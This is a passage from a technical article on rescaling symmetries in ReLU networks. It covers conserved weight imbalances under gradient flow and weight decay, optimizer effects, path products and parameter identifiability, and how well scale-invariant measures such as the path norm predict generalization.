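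d/dt (‖w‖² + b² − ‖v‖²) = −2(w·g_w + b·g_b − v·g_v) = 0.

The bias counts as an incoming weight here. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived this law and several others from symmetries of the loss, much as physicists derive conservation of energy from time symmetry.

In a network with one hidden layer, the law determines the scale completely. Within a rescaling class, the product of a neuron's two norms is fixed, and each value of the imbalance corresponds to exactly one scale. The starting imbalances and the class in which training ends therefore determine every weight. In the one-neuron example c·ReLU(ax), the minima lie on the curve ac = 1. If training starts at a = c = 0.1, the imbalance is 0, so gradient flow ends at (1, 1). It cannot reach the equivalent minimum (10, 0.1) from that start, because the imbalance there is 99.99.

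Du and colleagues argue that this is why trained layers tend to have similar sizes. If the weights start small, the imbalances also start small, and they stay small while the weights grow. They tested this on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. In one run, the three layers started with sums of squares of about 10, 1 and 0.1, and after 10,000 steps these were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The gap between the first two layers grew only from about 9 to 9.9, while their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2.

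These are totals for whole layers, though. Imbalances of 35 and −35 in two neurons would cancel, so the test can't show that individual neurons are balanced. The starting imbalance also isn't always small compared with the weights. Standard initialization schemes make a weight's variance inversely proportional to its neuron's number of inputs. A neuron in a layer of 500 that feeds ten outputs then starts with a squared incoming norm about 50 times its squared outgoing norm, and gradient flow preserves the difference between the two.

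### Weight decay removes the imbalance

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With strength μ, it adds −μθ to the rate of change of each weight θ, and so adds −2μ‖w‖² to the rate of change of ‖w‖². The outgoing weights shrink in the same way. For the imbalance δ this leaves

dδ/dt = −2μδ, so δ(t) = e^(−2μt)·δ(0).

Kunin and colleagues derived this decay for neural networks. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves it for tensor networks, which are models built by multiplying arrays of numbers, and notes that the proof needs only the symmetry, however the parts are connected.

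You can reach the same conclusion from the training objective alone. Gradient descent with weight decay minimizes the loss plus μ/2 times the sum of squared weights. Balancing an unbalanced neuron lowers the sum of squares without changing the loss, so a network that minimizes this total has no unbalanced neurons. Yang and colleagues stated this result for ReLU networks in 2022.

This is a serious answer to the complaint that a standard scale is only a convention. Of all the possible rules, weight decay picks the balanced one, and it picks it during ordinary training. (If the weight decay leaves out the biases, as it often does, the incoming norm in the balance condition leaves them out too.)

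But training has to run long enough. Time t in the formula is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With the learning rate of 0.1 and μ = 0.0001 that Kunin and colleagues used, halving the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps. They made 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training photographs. That comes to about 39,000 steps, so a little under half of the starting imbalance would remain. At μ = 0.005, the imbalance halves about every 700 steps.

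Kunin and colleagues checked the theory on VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. The difference between the squared norms of two neighbouring layers' channels closely followed the predicted curves. It fell exponentially to zero with strong weight decay, but changed in a more complicated way that depended on the data when weight decay was weaker. Pal and Rai found that trained ResNets were near a standard scale and that a plain convolutional network was further from it.

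### Finite steps and noisy gradients

Real training takes steps of some size η. Squaring w − ηg_w gives ‖w‖² − 2ηw·g_w + η²‖g_w‖². The middle terms for the incoming and outgoing weights cancel because of the symmetry, so one step changes the imbalance by exactly

η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²),

where g_in and g_out are the gradients for all the incoming and all the outgoing weights. In the earlier example of a single training step, neuron A's imbalance went from 21 to 20.996. In the rescaled version it went from −399.75 to −399.67.

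*Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) proves the layer-by-layer version of this formula and measures the total change over training in small networks without biases. In one set of runs, a learning rate ten times smaller cut the total change roughly fourteenfold. The conservation law is therefore a good approximation when the learning rate is small, at least in networks like these.

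In the one-neuron example, write ρ = ac − 1 for the error. The gradient is ρc for a and ρa for c, so one step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²ρ². Unless the steps are very large, this shrinks the imbalance. The shrinking stops once the network fits its example, because ρ is then zero. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies this effect in a series of simple models and finds that larger steps, which keep the weights oscillating, push them further towards balanced and flatter minima.

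The oscillation starts when the curvature exceeds 2/η, because a step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it began. Many networks train with their largest Hessian eigenvalue hovering around this value, a regime called the edge of stability. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) shows that in a model with two weights, the oscillation shrinks the imbalance but can die out before the imbalance reaches zero.

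Their result also limits where training can end. In the one-neuron example, the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is a² + c², so a minimum is stable only if a² + c² ≤ 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, which rules out (10, 0.1), where the eigenvalue is 100.01. This somewhat weakens the argument of Dinh and colleagues, because gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle at their arbitrarily sharp minima. The limit still allows a minimum near (4.47, 0.22), where one weight is about 20 times the other.

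Noise keeps the process going in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because gradient estimates from small batches usually don't vanish at a minimum. Every batch has the same rescaling symmetry, so the formula for the change in imbalance still holds, and the η² term keeps adding up throughout training. Hofmann shows that noise in the training targets has this effect in his simple models even when the steps are small. The process can be slow, taking about 6,900 steps to halve the one-neuron imbalance with η = 0.1 and a typical error of 0.1, and a hundred times as many with η = 0.01.

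The drift stops when the incoming and outgoing gradients have the same average squared size, which differs from having equal weight norms. *Learning the identity* (2026) derives this condition for adjacent layers with no activation function between them and connects it to a theory of gradient balance by Ziyin and colleagues. Suppose a ReLU neuron with one outgoing weight receives 100 independent standard normal inputs, and the errors are random and unrelated to those inputs. The average squared gradients are then equal when the incoming norm is ten times the size of the outgoing weight, so a neuron that starts with equal norms would drift away from equality.

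Noise and weight decay can therefore push the weights toward different scales. When both act, the imbalance settles at roughly η/(2μ) times the difference between the average squared gradient norms. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and μ = 0.0001, that factor is 500, so even a small difference in gradients can keep a neuron visibly unbalanced.

### Momentum, Adam and AdamW

Momentum moves the weights by a running average of past gradients. Kunin and colleagues found that, for most standard settings, adding it makes the imbalance change faster or slower but leaves the shape of its curve nearly the same.

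The conservation law holds only if each weight moves in proportion to its own gradient, but Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. As long as the gradients keep a steady sign and size, all weights move at about the same speed. In the one-neuron example, a and c then grow together, and training conserves a − c instead of a² − c².

| Training | Start (a, c) | Conserved | End (a, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
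| Gradient flow | (0.1, 0.1) | a² − c² = 0 | (1, 1) |
| Gradient flow | (2, 0.1) | a² − c² = 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) |
| Equal-speed steps, as in simplified Adam | (2, 0.1) | a − c = 1.9 | (2.33, 0.43) |
| Gradient flow with weak weight decay, run for long | (2, 0.1) | neither | almost (1, 1) |

The first three runs end with exactly the function ReLU(x), and the last comes very close to it.

The way the decay enters also matters. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam can come to rest only where the gradient of the original loss is −μθ. Putting this into the symmetry identity gives equal squared norms, so Adam's resting points are balanced as well. AdamW, a common variant, applies the decay directly to the weights and leaves it out of the division. If sᵢ is the number by which it divides the gradient of weight θᵢ, its average step is zero where that gradient equals −μsᵢθᵢ. The symmetry then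 requires

Σ sᵢθᵢ² over the incoming weights = Σ sᵢθᵢ² over the outgoing weights.

AdamW balances the squared weights only after multiplying each by its typical gradient size. If those sizes differ between the incoming and outgoing weights, their norms can differ too. This calculation ignores fluctuations around the average. Du and colleagues left the invariants of adaptive methods as an open problem.

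### Bad starting scales and their remedies

Neyshabur and colleagues showed with their rescaled starts that the starting scale can also determine whether training works. Their remedy, Path-SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a derivative from the L2 path norm calculation. That derivative is the sum, over every path through the weight, of the squared product of the other weights on the path.

For neuron A's outgoing weight this sum is 25. If the loss again rises by one unit per unit of output at x = (1, 1), the gradient is 7, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.01 × 7/25 = 0.0028, from 2 to 1.9972. After rescaling A by 1/10, the sum is 0.25 and the gradient is 0.7, so the step lowers the weight by 0.028, from 20 to 19.972. Both weights fall by 0.14%. In general, if rescaling multiplies a weight by d, it divides the gradient by d and the sum by d², so the step is also multiplied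 by d. Networks that start in the same rescaling class therefore remain rescalings of each other after every step. Du and colleagues note that Path-SGD beat both gradient descent and AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, on several classification tasks.

G-SGD (Meng et al., 2019) gets the same invariance by optimizing the products of weights along basis paths. Uhlmann (2026), in *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications*, splits each layer's weight matrix into row scales, column scales and a standardized matrix, takes the gradient step on the standardized matrix, and then restores the scales. With momentum, the running average must also be kept in standardized form. He argues that errors from an arbitrary scale are systematic and so won't average out over many steps, but he supports the method with mathematical arguments and no training runs.

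Lebeurrier and colleagues keep ordinary gradient descent and change only where it starts. Their method, PathCond, uses the path kernel, a matrix P that describes how training on the weights moves the path products. If J holds the derivatives of the path products with respect to the weights, then P = JJᵀ, and under gradient flow the path products Φ change at the rate

dΦ/dt = −P · (gradient of the loss with respect to Φ).

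Neuron A's kernel, before and after rescaling by 1/10, is

[ 13  12 ; 12  20 ] and [ 400.09  0.12 ; 0.12  400.16 ].

The path products and the gradient with respect to them are the same in both versions. Only P differs, because a product such as w·v changes by v for each unit change in w, and rescaling changes v. In the original network, a training step that acts on one path product changes the other about as much, since the two paths share the outgoing weight. In the rescaled network, the two products change almost independently, and 20 to 30 times as fast. This explains how two networks with identical path products can learn so differently.

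To imitate gradient descent on the path products, PathCond looks for the rescaling that brings P close to a multiple of the identity matrix. P has one row for every path, so it is far too large to compute. Lebeurrier and colleagues therefore use one number per weight, the same sum that Path-SGD divides by, and choose the rescaling that makes these numbers as equal as possible. For neuron A they are 4, 4 and 25. If A were the only neuron, PathCond would rescale it by about 0.63, which makes all three equal to 10 and also balances the neuron. This shortcut doesn't quite match the aim, because the version rescaled by 1/10 has a kernel much closer to a multiple of the identity. In larger networks, PathCond and balancing generally disagree.

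At best, PathCond saved a third of the training passes needed to reach 99% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. That was in a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained at a learning rate of 0.001. Deeper networks gained less, and so did networks trained at higher learning rates. A convolutional network reached a best test accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% from the usual initialization. PathCond rescales the network only once, before training, which takes at most about as much computation as one pass through the data. But the fully connected networks used batch normalization after every hidden layer, so they were not the plain ReLU networks that the theory covers.

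### What the trained scale records

Training does narrow down the scale, but the result depends on the starting weights and the optimizer. In the table above, gradient flow reaches ReLU(x) with a = 1 or a = 2.06 depending on where it started, and from the same start the simplified Adam reaches it with a = 2.33. The larger weight therefore comes from a choice the engineer made before training, so the network's computation doesn't explain it. With Path-SGD, if a hidden neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by ten at the start and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the incoming weights end up ten times larger after training, even though the network computes the same function in the same way.

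A neuron that is off for every training example is another awkward case. Its gradients are all zero, so without weight decay its weights keep the size they had when it permanently switched off. An outgoing weight of 20 on such a neuron has no effect on any training prediction.

Raw weight sizes can be good predictors of a network's accuracy. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small convolutional networks from simple statistics of their weights, without running the networks on any images, and reported an R² above 0.98. Rescaling a ReLU network would change these statistics but not its accuracy, so the predictor depends on training keeping the scale close to that of the networks it was fitted to. Its success may also partly reflect the learning rate or the initialization, which affect both the weights and the accuracy. Weight sizes can therefore help predict a network's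 accuracy, but this evidence is a poor basis for citing them to explain it.

Bushnaq doubts that the conserved quantities reveal much about the inside of a network. In the forum post *PSA*, he writes that a ball of gas with high energy behaves very differently from one with low energy, so you learn a lot from knowing its conserved energy. From a neuron's imbalance, you learn only where the network sits along a direction in which the loss is flat, and neighbouring networks along that direction behave in basically the same way. He thinks such quantities may help with the bookkeeping in a calculation about learning, but expects little more from them.

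Some commenters on *PSA* agree. One adds that, as a rule of thumb, information that depends on the activation function being exactly a ReLU is rarely useful for interpreting networks. Another objects that some symmetries belong to a particular trained network and can appear or vanish during training. For example, if several neurons in a layer are active for every input, you can mix them with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer, which allows far more freedom than rescaling. A response in the thread points out that earlier work on degenerate networks already covers these cases, and Bushnaq expects their conserved quantities to be equally uninteresting.

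A third reply is that the gradient is more informative precisely because rescaling changes it. Its author once chose the scales that minimized the total size of the gradient, and reports that this sped up learning and let networks of more than 100 layers train without skip connections. The report is anecdotal, with no published figures, but it is consistent with the PathCond results. The author adds that normalization layers seem to achieve the same thing.

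Bushnaq's comparison with physics works for finished networks but less well for networks in training. Two networks that start with different imbalances can compute the same function at first and still develop differently. In Wang's example, training from one split of the scale left eight neurons sharing the computation, while training from another left a single neuron doing all of it. The starting imbalance therefore helps to explain why training produced one mechanism rather than the other. Inferring it from the finished weights is less reliable, because weight decay may have erased the imbalance, and rescaling the network afterwards can change it without changing the mechanism.

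## Whether path products identify the network's mechanism

Wang's two trained networks compute the same function, one with eight neurons and the other with one. To describe that difference, an explanation needs quantities that don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights but do depend on how the network works. Path products are an obvious candidate, but they could leave out part of the mechanism, or they could differ between networks that work in the same way.

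### The missing signs

Path products do leave something out, because they cannot distinguish ReLU(x) from −ReLU(−x). The same problem can affect one neuron in a larger network. In the running example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 6·ReLU(x₂), reversing the signs of all of neuron A's weights gives

−2·ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂) + 6·ReLU(x₂).

Every path through A contains two reversed weights, so its product stays the same. But A is now off at (1, 1), and the output there drops from 20 to 6.

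Stock and Gribonval prove that path products and weight signs together determine the weights up to rescaling if every hidden neuron has at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight. Other weights can be zero. The signs of the biases follow from the path products and the weight signs.

For example, if neuron A's outgoing weight is a positive number v, its incoming weights must be 6/v and 8/v, so changing v only rescales A. The theorem needs its condition because an outgoing weight of 0 would make both path products 0 whatever the incoming weights were.

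The signs add little information. In a network without zero weights, the only sign changes that preserve every path product reverse whole neurons, as with A, so one sign per hidden neuron is enough. Lebeurrier and colleagues describe an image network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, which needs 1,500 signs in addition to the products along its 2,041,010 basis paths.

### Same function, different path products

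Networks that compute the same function can also have different path products. For example, you can split neuron A into two copies, each with half its outgoing weight. You can also add two neurons that both compute ReLU(x₁), with outgoing weights k and −k, so that their contributions cancel. Either change alters the path products but not the output.

| | L1 path norm | L2 path norm | A's share of the squared path products |
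|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 11.7 | 74% |
| A split into two | 20 | 9.3 | 58% (both copies) |
| Cancelling pair added, k = 100 | 220 | 141.9 | 0.5% |

Splitting A replaces the products 6 and 8 with 3, 4, 3 and 4, so the L1 path norm stays the same and the L2 path norm falls. The cancelling pair raises both norms, which grow without limit as k increases. The pair also makes A look unimportant, although A's contribution is unchanged.

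Dead neurons, which are off for every input, have a similar effect. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron receives only outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, it never switches on, but its path products can be arbitrarily large.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for freedom in the weights that goes beyond rescaling and reordering. Besides dead neurons, they describe three sources:

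- Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be on for the same input, in which case the weight between them can change without any effect.
- A later neuron may be off wherever a change to the earlier weights would show.
- The outputs of a layer may always satisfy some linear equation. For example, two copies of a neuron have equal outputs, so a neuron in the next layer can put more weight on one and less on the other.

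A small network that computes |x| can have a connection between two neurons that are never on together. Its first hidden layer has C = ReLU(x) and D = ReLU(−x), its second has E = ReLU(D − wC) and G = ReLU(C), and its output is E + G. C is on only for positive x and E only for negative x, so the network returns |x| for every w ≥ 0. Its L1 path norm is 2 + w, which is 2 for w = 0 and 1,002 for w = 1,000.

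Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by measuring functional dimension, the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter a network's function. Its maximum equals the number of basis paths, which is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. If a network's functional dimension is below this maximum, some small changes to its path products do not affect the function.

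The researchers drew 5,000 random weight settings for each network shape. Each network had one output and as many inputs as neurons per hidden layer. For each setting, they computed the output's gradient with respect to the weights at many random inputs. The number of linearly independent gradients gives the dimension, and the table shows how many networks reached the maximum.

| Neurons per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
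|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The shortfalls often came in steps of about the layer width. A dead neuron should reduce the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of neurons that are never on together should reduce it by only one, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect the other two sources.

These figures describe small, untrained networks, and they may be too low because a random sample of inputs can miss the regions where some weights matter. Widening the hidden layers raised the share of networks at the maximum only when the number of inputs grew with the width. With the number of inputs fixed at five, wider hidden layers slightly reduced that share.

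### What the function reveals where neurons switch

A neuron's switching boundary is the set of inputs where it switches on or off. For neuron A, this is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. The output is continuous across the line, but crossing from the off side to the on side adds 6 to its slope in x₁ and 8 to its slope in x₂. These are the two path products through A. Together they form the gradient jump, a vector of length 10, which is the product of A's incoming and outgoing norms.

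*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives the general formula for the jump at a boundary. In a network with one hidden layer, if several neurons share a boundary, the size of the jump is each neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming norm, summed over those neurons. The two halves of a split A give 5·1 + 5·1 = 10, the same as the original. The cancelling pair gives k − k = 0, so its boundary can't be detected from the function. In deeper networks, the jump at one neuron's boundary is the sum of the path products over all paths through that neuron whose other neurons are on. The function therefore determines sums of path products, but it determines the individual products only when something else separates them.

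A unit's boundary and jump also do not show on which side the unit is active. The terms 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) and 2·ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂) bend along the same line by the same amount and differ only by the linear function 6x₁ + 8x₂. Choosing between them requires the slope of the whole function. Reversing A would subtract 6x₁ + 8x₂ from the output, reversing B would subtract 6x₂, and reversing both would subtract 6x₁ + 14x₂. None of these is zero, so the function determines both directions.

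Stock and Gribonval turn this into an exact condition for networks with one hidden layer. The outputs on some bounded set of inputs determine the weights, up to rescaling and reordering, exactly when

- no two hidden neurons share a boundary, and
- for every non-empty group of hidden neurons, the path products through the group do not sum to zero for every input and output.

Their example of a network that fails the second condition is

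ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.

In the left-hand network, the path products from the input are −1 and 1, which sum to zero. Reversing the signs of both neurons' input weights and biases therefore changes the output only by a constant, which the output bias can offset. For inputs between 0 and 1, both neurons are off in the left-hand network and on in the right-hand one.

Whether the weights can be identified also depends on the range of inputs. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) breaks the first condition, because both neurons switch at 0. Its values on the whole real line still determine the weights. But the network 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 also equals |x| for every x up to 1, and differs from it only above 1. If the data never exceed 1, no test of outputs on those data can distinguish the two networks.

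### How bends reveal the later layers

In deeper networks, the boundaries of later neurons bend, and Rolnick and Körding used these bends to recover the weights. Take the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1). The first-layer neurons switch at the straight lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The boundary of the second-layer neuron has three pieces:

- x₁ = 1, where x₂ is negative
- x₁ + x₂ = 1, where both inputs are positive
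- x₂ = 1, where x₁ is negative

The second-layer boundary bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it meets the first-layer boundaries. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer, so the bends show the order of the layers. They also show the weights between the layers. At (1, 0), the boundary's equation changes from x₁ = 1 to x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the added x₂ term comes from ReLU(x₂) switching on with weight 1. If that weight were 3, the middle piece would be x₁ + 3x₂ = 1 and the bend at (1, 0) would be sharper.

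The recovery theorem therefore requires every neuron's boundary to cross the boundary of every neuron in the next layer. Without a crossing, there is no bend from which to read the weight between the two neurons. The theorem also requires each change of activation pattern to change the function's slope, since otherwise part of a boundary would be invisible. Finally, the boundaries must cross in a typical way. For example, in a network with two inputs, no three boundary lines can meet at one point.

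Grillo and Montúfar point out that these conditions guarantee a unique answer only among networks that also meet them, and leave open on which side of its boundary each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. An example by Ramakrishnan in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that this ambiguity occurs. Grillo and Montúfar remove it by also requiring that products of the weight matrices, restricted to any choice of active neurons, have the highest possible rank. This requirement holds for almost all weight settings and rules out the kind of cancellation in Stock and Gribonval's example.

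Several theorems show which network shapes allow recovery. In 2020, Phuong and Lampert proved that some region of weight space allows recovery, at least among typical weight settings, if no layer is wider than the one before and the input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), gave geometric conditions under which two networks with the same layer widths and the same outputs on a given set of inputs must have the same weights, up to rescaling and reordering. Grigsby and colleagues covered networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar have since required only that the input and each hidden layer have at least two neurons, and their result compares each network in the region with all others of the same shape, including atypical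 ones.

These theorems mostly prove that such weights exist, so the region they occupy could be small. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) bounds its size for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. For typical weights in these networks, recovery fails only for certain sign patterns in the second hidden layer. The recoverable share of weight space is between 84% and 92% with five neurons in each hidden layer, and between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten.

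The contrast with the 48% that Grigsby and colleagues found for three hidden layers of ten neurons suggests that depth makes recovery much harder, though their sampling may explain part of the gap. Training can also produce weights that random sampling almost never does. For example, all eight neurons in one of Wang's trained networks turn towards the same target, whereas two random neurons almost never share a boundary.

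### Networks with no neuron to spare

If hidden symmetries came only from duplicate and dead neurons, you could merge or delete those neurons and then trust the path products. But Gegenfurtner and colleagues found symmetries in networks where every neuron is needed. These three networks compute the same function:

1. ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)
2. ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))
3. ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1)

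At (3, 1), for example, all three return 1. Network 1 subtracts the threshold of 1 in the second layer, and network 2 subtracts it in the first. They give the same output because the second-layer neuron can be on only if x₁ is above 1, and the first-layer neuron for x₁ is then on in both networks. The threshold can also be divided between the layers in infinitely many ways. Network 3 differs more, because one of its neurons computes x₁ − x₂, which no neuron in the other two computes.

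None of these networks works with fewer neurons. With only one neuron in the first layer, the output could depend on only one weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. Yet the networks' path products differ. Networks 1 and 2 have an L1 path norm of 3, and network 3 has one of 4.

Checking a network two layers at a time is not enough to rule out such symmetries. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which the function of each pair of adjacent layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine all the weights. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) also reports symmetries that span three or more layers, and claims to identify a complete set of symmetries.

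### Redundancy or a different mechanism

These differences may be redundancy, like the arbitrary scale. Pal and Rai hold that a quantity describes only the particular weights if it can change while the function stays the same. This principle would rule out most individual path products, but an explanation could still cite the gradient jumps, which depend only on the function. Alternatively, networks 1 and 3 may really work differently, and a good explanation should then include the difference.

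Deleting parts of a network helps decide between these readings. If you delete A from the running example, the output at (1, 1) falls by 14, whether or not A has been rescaled. If you split A and then delete one copy, the output falls by only 7. If you delete the neuron that receives only x₂ from network 1, the output at (3, 1) rises from 1 to 2, but deleting the corresponding neuron from network 3 leaves it at 1.

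These results can be predicted from the path products and signs, but not from the function alone. The path products and signs determine the weights up to rescaling, and rescaling a network before deleting something gives the same function as rescaling it afterwards. This is a good reason to treat split neurons, cancelling pairs and the differences between networks 1 and 3 as differences of mechanism. However, the path products and signs don't predict the effect of every intervention. Adding 1 to A's output raises f by 2 in the original network and by 20 in the version rescaled by 1/10.

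Other differences in path products are redundant even by this test. Deleting a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all negative changes nothing, and neither does deleting the connection from C to E in the network for |x|. The products of paths through them can be huge, so an explanation that ranks connections by path products alone could put useless ones at the top.

Ignoring every path that is never on does not fix this. Such a path adds nothing to the output, but its connections can still matter by keeping another neuron off. Suppose the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, and the network is ReLU(ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁)). It returns 1 when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0, and 0 otherwise. The path from x₁ is never on for any of the four inputs, and small changes to its weights have no effect on the output, but deleting the path changes the output at (1, 1) from 0 to 1.

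## Whether invariant measures predict better

An invariant measure, which rescaling cannot change, is not necessarily informative. For example, the number of weights in a network is invariant, but training does not change it either. A measure that rescaling can change may still predict well as long as nobody has rescaled the networks. Researchers have tested both kinds of measure for predicting how well a network generalizes and for choosing which weights to remove.

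### Ranking thousands of small networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) made the first large comparison. Its main analysis covered 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, depth, width, optimizer and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Training stopped when the loss reached about 0.01, so nearly all the networks fitted their training images. They still differed widely in generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy.

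Jiang and colleagues tested whether each of about 40 measures ranked the networks correctly by this gap. They first merged batch normalization into the weights, because Dinh and colleagues had shown how easily reparameterizing a network alters its sharpness.

Their basic score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed one. But a measure can get a high τ by tracking a single setting. One that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore added a second score, Ψ, which compares networks that differ in only one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on Ψ.

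| Measure | Unchanged by rescaling? | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | approximately | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Ordinary sharpness | no | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | yes | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | no | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | yes | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Norm of all the weights | no | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | yes | −0.175 | −0.154 |
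| Spectral bound | no | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The spectral bound, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, ranked the networks largely backwards. Relative sharpness did best. Its τ of 0.484 means it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added scored 0.714 on τ and 0.487 on Ψ. Jiang and colleagues repeated the main experiment five times and also trained networks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with similar results, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

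In the table, invariant measures don't consistently predict better than the others. The path norm predicts far better than the spectral bound, but gradient variance, which rescaling changes, predicts nearly as well as the path norm and much better than the Fisher–Rao norm. The measures also differ in many ways besides invariance, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing the scale.

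The two sharpness rows are closer to a direct test because both measures are based on the weight change that raises the loss most. Making the changes relative to the weights raised both scores. But when Jiang and colleagues used random changes instead, the relative version had a higher τ (0.365 against 0.293) and a lower Ψ (0.315 against 0.360). A cleaner experiment would calculate the same measure before and after putting every network on a standard scale.

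The dropout results are perhaps the best evidence in this study for removing the scale. More dropout usually reduced the generalization gap but came with larger weights. Among networks that differed only in dropout, the weight norm therefore correlated with the gap in the wrong direction (−0.516), as did ordinary sharpness (−0.359). The path norm (0.270), the Fisher–Rao norm (0.147) and relative sharpness (0.148) correlated in the right direction, though only weakly, but the relative measure based on random changes did not (−0.215).

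Much of the path norm's success comes from depth. It scored 0.934 among networks that differed only in depth, but averaged about 0.21 over the other six settings. The Fisher–Rao norm scored −0.553 for depth, perhaps because it tends to grow with the number of layers, while the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps.

### Worst cases instead of averages

A measure can predict well on average but always fail in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) therefore looked at the worst case. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as two layers versus three. Each configuration had ten networks with different random starts, so each pair allowed up to 100 comparisons. They discarded pairs whose generalization gaps differed by no more than noise,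 and evaluated 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons.

Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of configurations. This is a severe standard, because one bad pair is enough to fail it. On average, the path norm again did well and spectral measures did badly. Measures based on norms predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the rest.

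However, the path norm's best result did not carry over. When only depth varied on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better on average than a coin flip. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and theirs did not, so a measure's success can depend on which networks are in the sample. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 pairs of networks that differed in width had gaps that stood out from the noise.

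A measure that changes under rescaling can still predict well if training fixes the scale. A support vector machine, a simpler classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, is an example. Multiplying its weights by ten leaves every classification unchanged, so their size is arbitrary until training fixes it. Training requires every example to score at least 1 on the correct side and chooses the smallest weights that meet this requirement. The norm of the trained weights is then 1 divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A small norm therefore means a large distance, which is a good reason to expect few errors on new examples.

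A bound on the error that uses this norm is therefore sound for weights that come straight from training. If you then divide the weights by ten, the formula gives a number ten times lower, but the classifier makes the same mistakes. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that such a bound cannot be expected to hold if the norm is changed after training. The same applies to raw weight sizes in ReLU networks. They can predict well because training controls the scale, so someone who controls the scale can make them misleading, as Pal and Rai did with error bars. Rescaling cannot change an invariant measure, but invariance does not make the measure more informative.

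Later work has done little to restore confidence in these measures. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures in use are fragile. Its tests include ResNets on CIFAR-10.

### Path-norm bounds on ImageNet

Proving a generalization bound is a more ambitious goal than ranking networks, because a bound must limit how large the gap between test and training loss can be on average. In their 2023 toolkit, Gonon and colleagues proved such a bound from the L1 path norm and were the first to calculate one for networks in everyday use, ResNets trained on the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet.

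The bound is the path norm multiplied by a factor that depends on the loss function, the network's shape and the number of training images. For ResNet-18 it comes to about

0.088 × √2 × (L1 path norm).

The training loss is usually between 1 and 2, so a useful bound should be around 1, which requires a path norm of about 10. The trained network's path norm was 1.3 × 10³⁰, which gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10²⁹, valid but too large to be informative.

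Older bounds multiply the norms of the layers' weights, and a bad rescaling can inflate that product without limit. Using the path norm helps because rescaling doesn't change it, but the resulting bound is still about 30 orders of magnitude too high.

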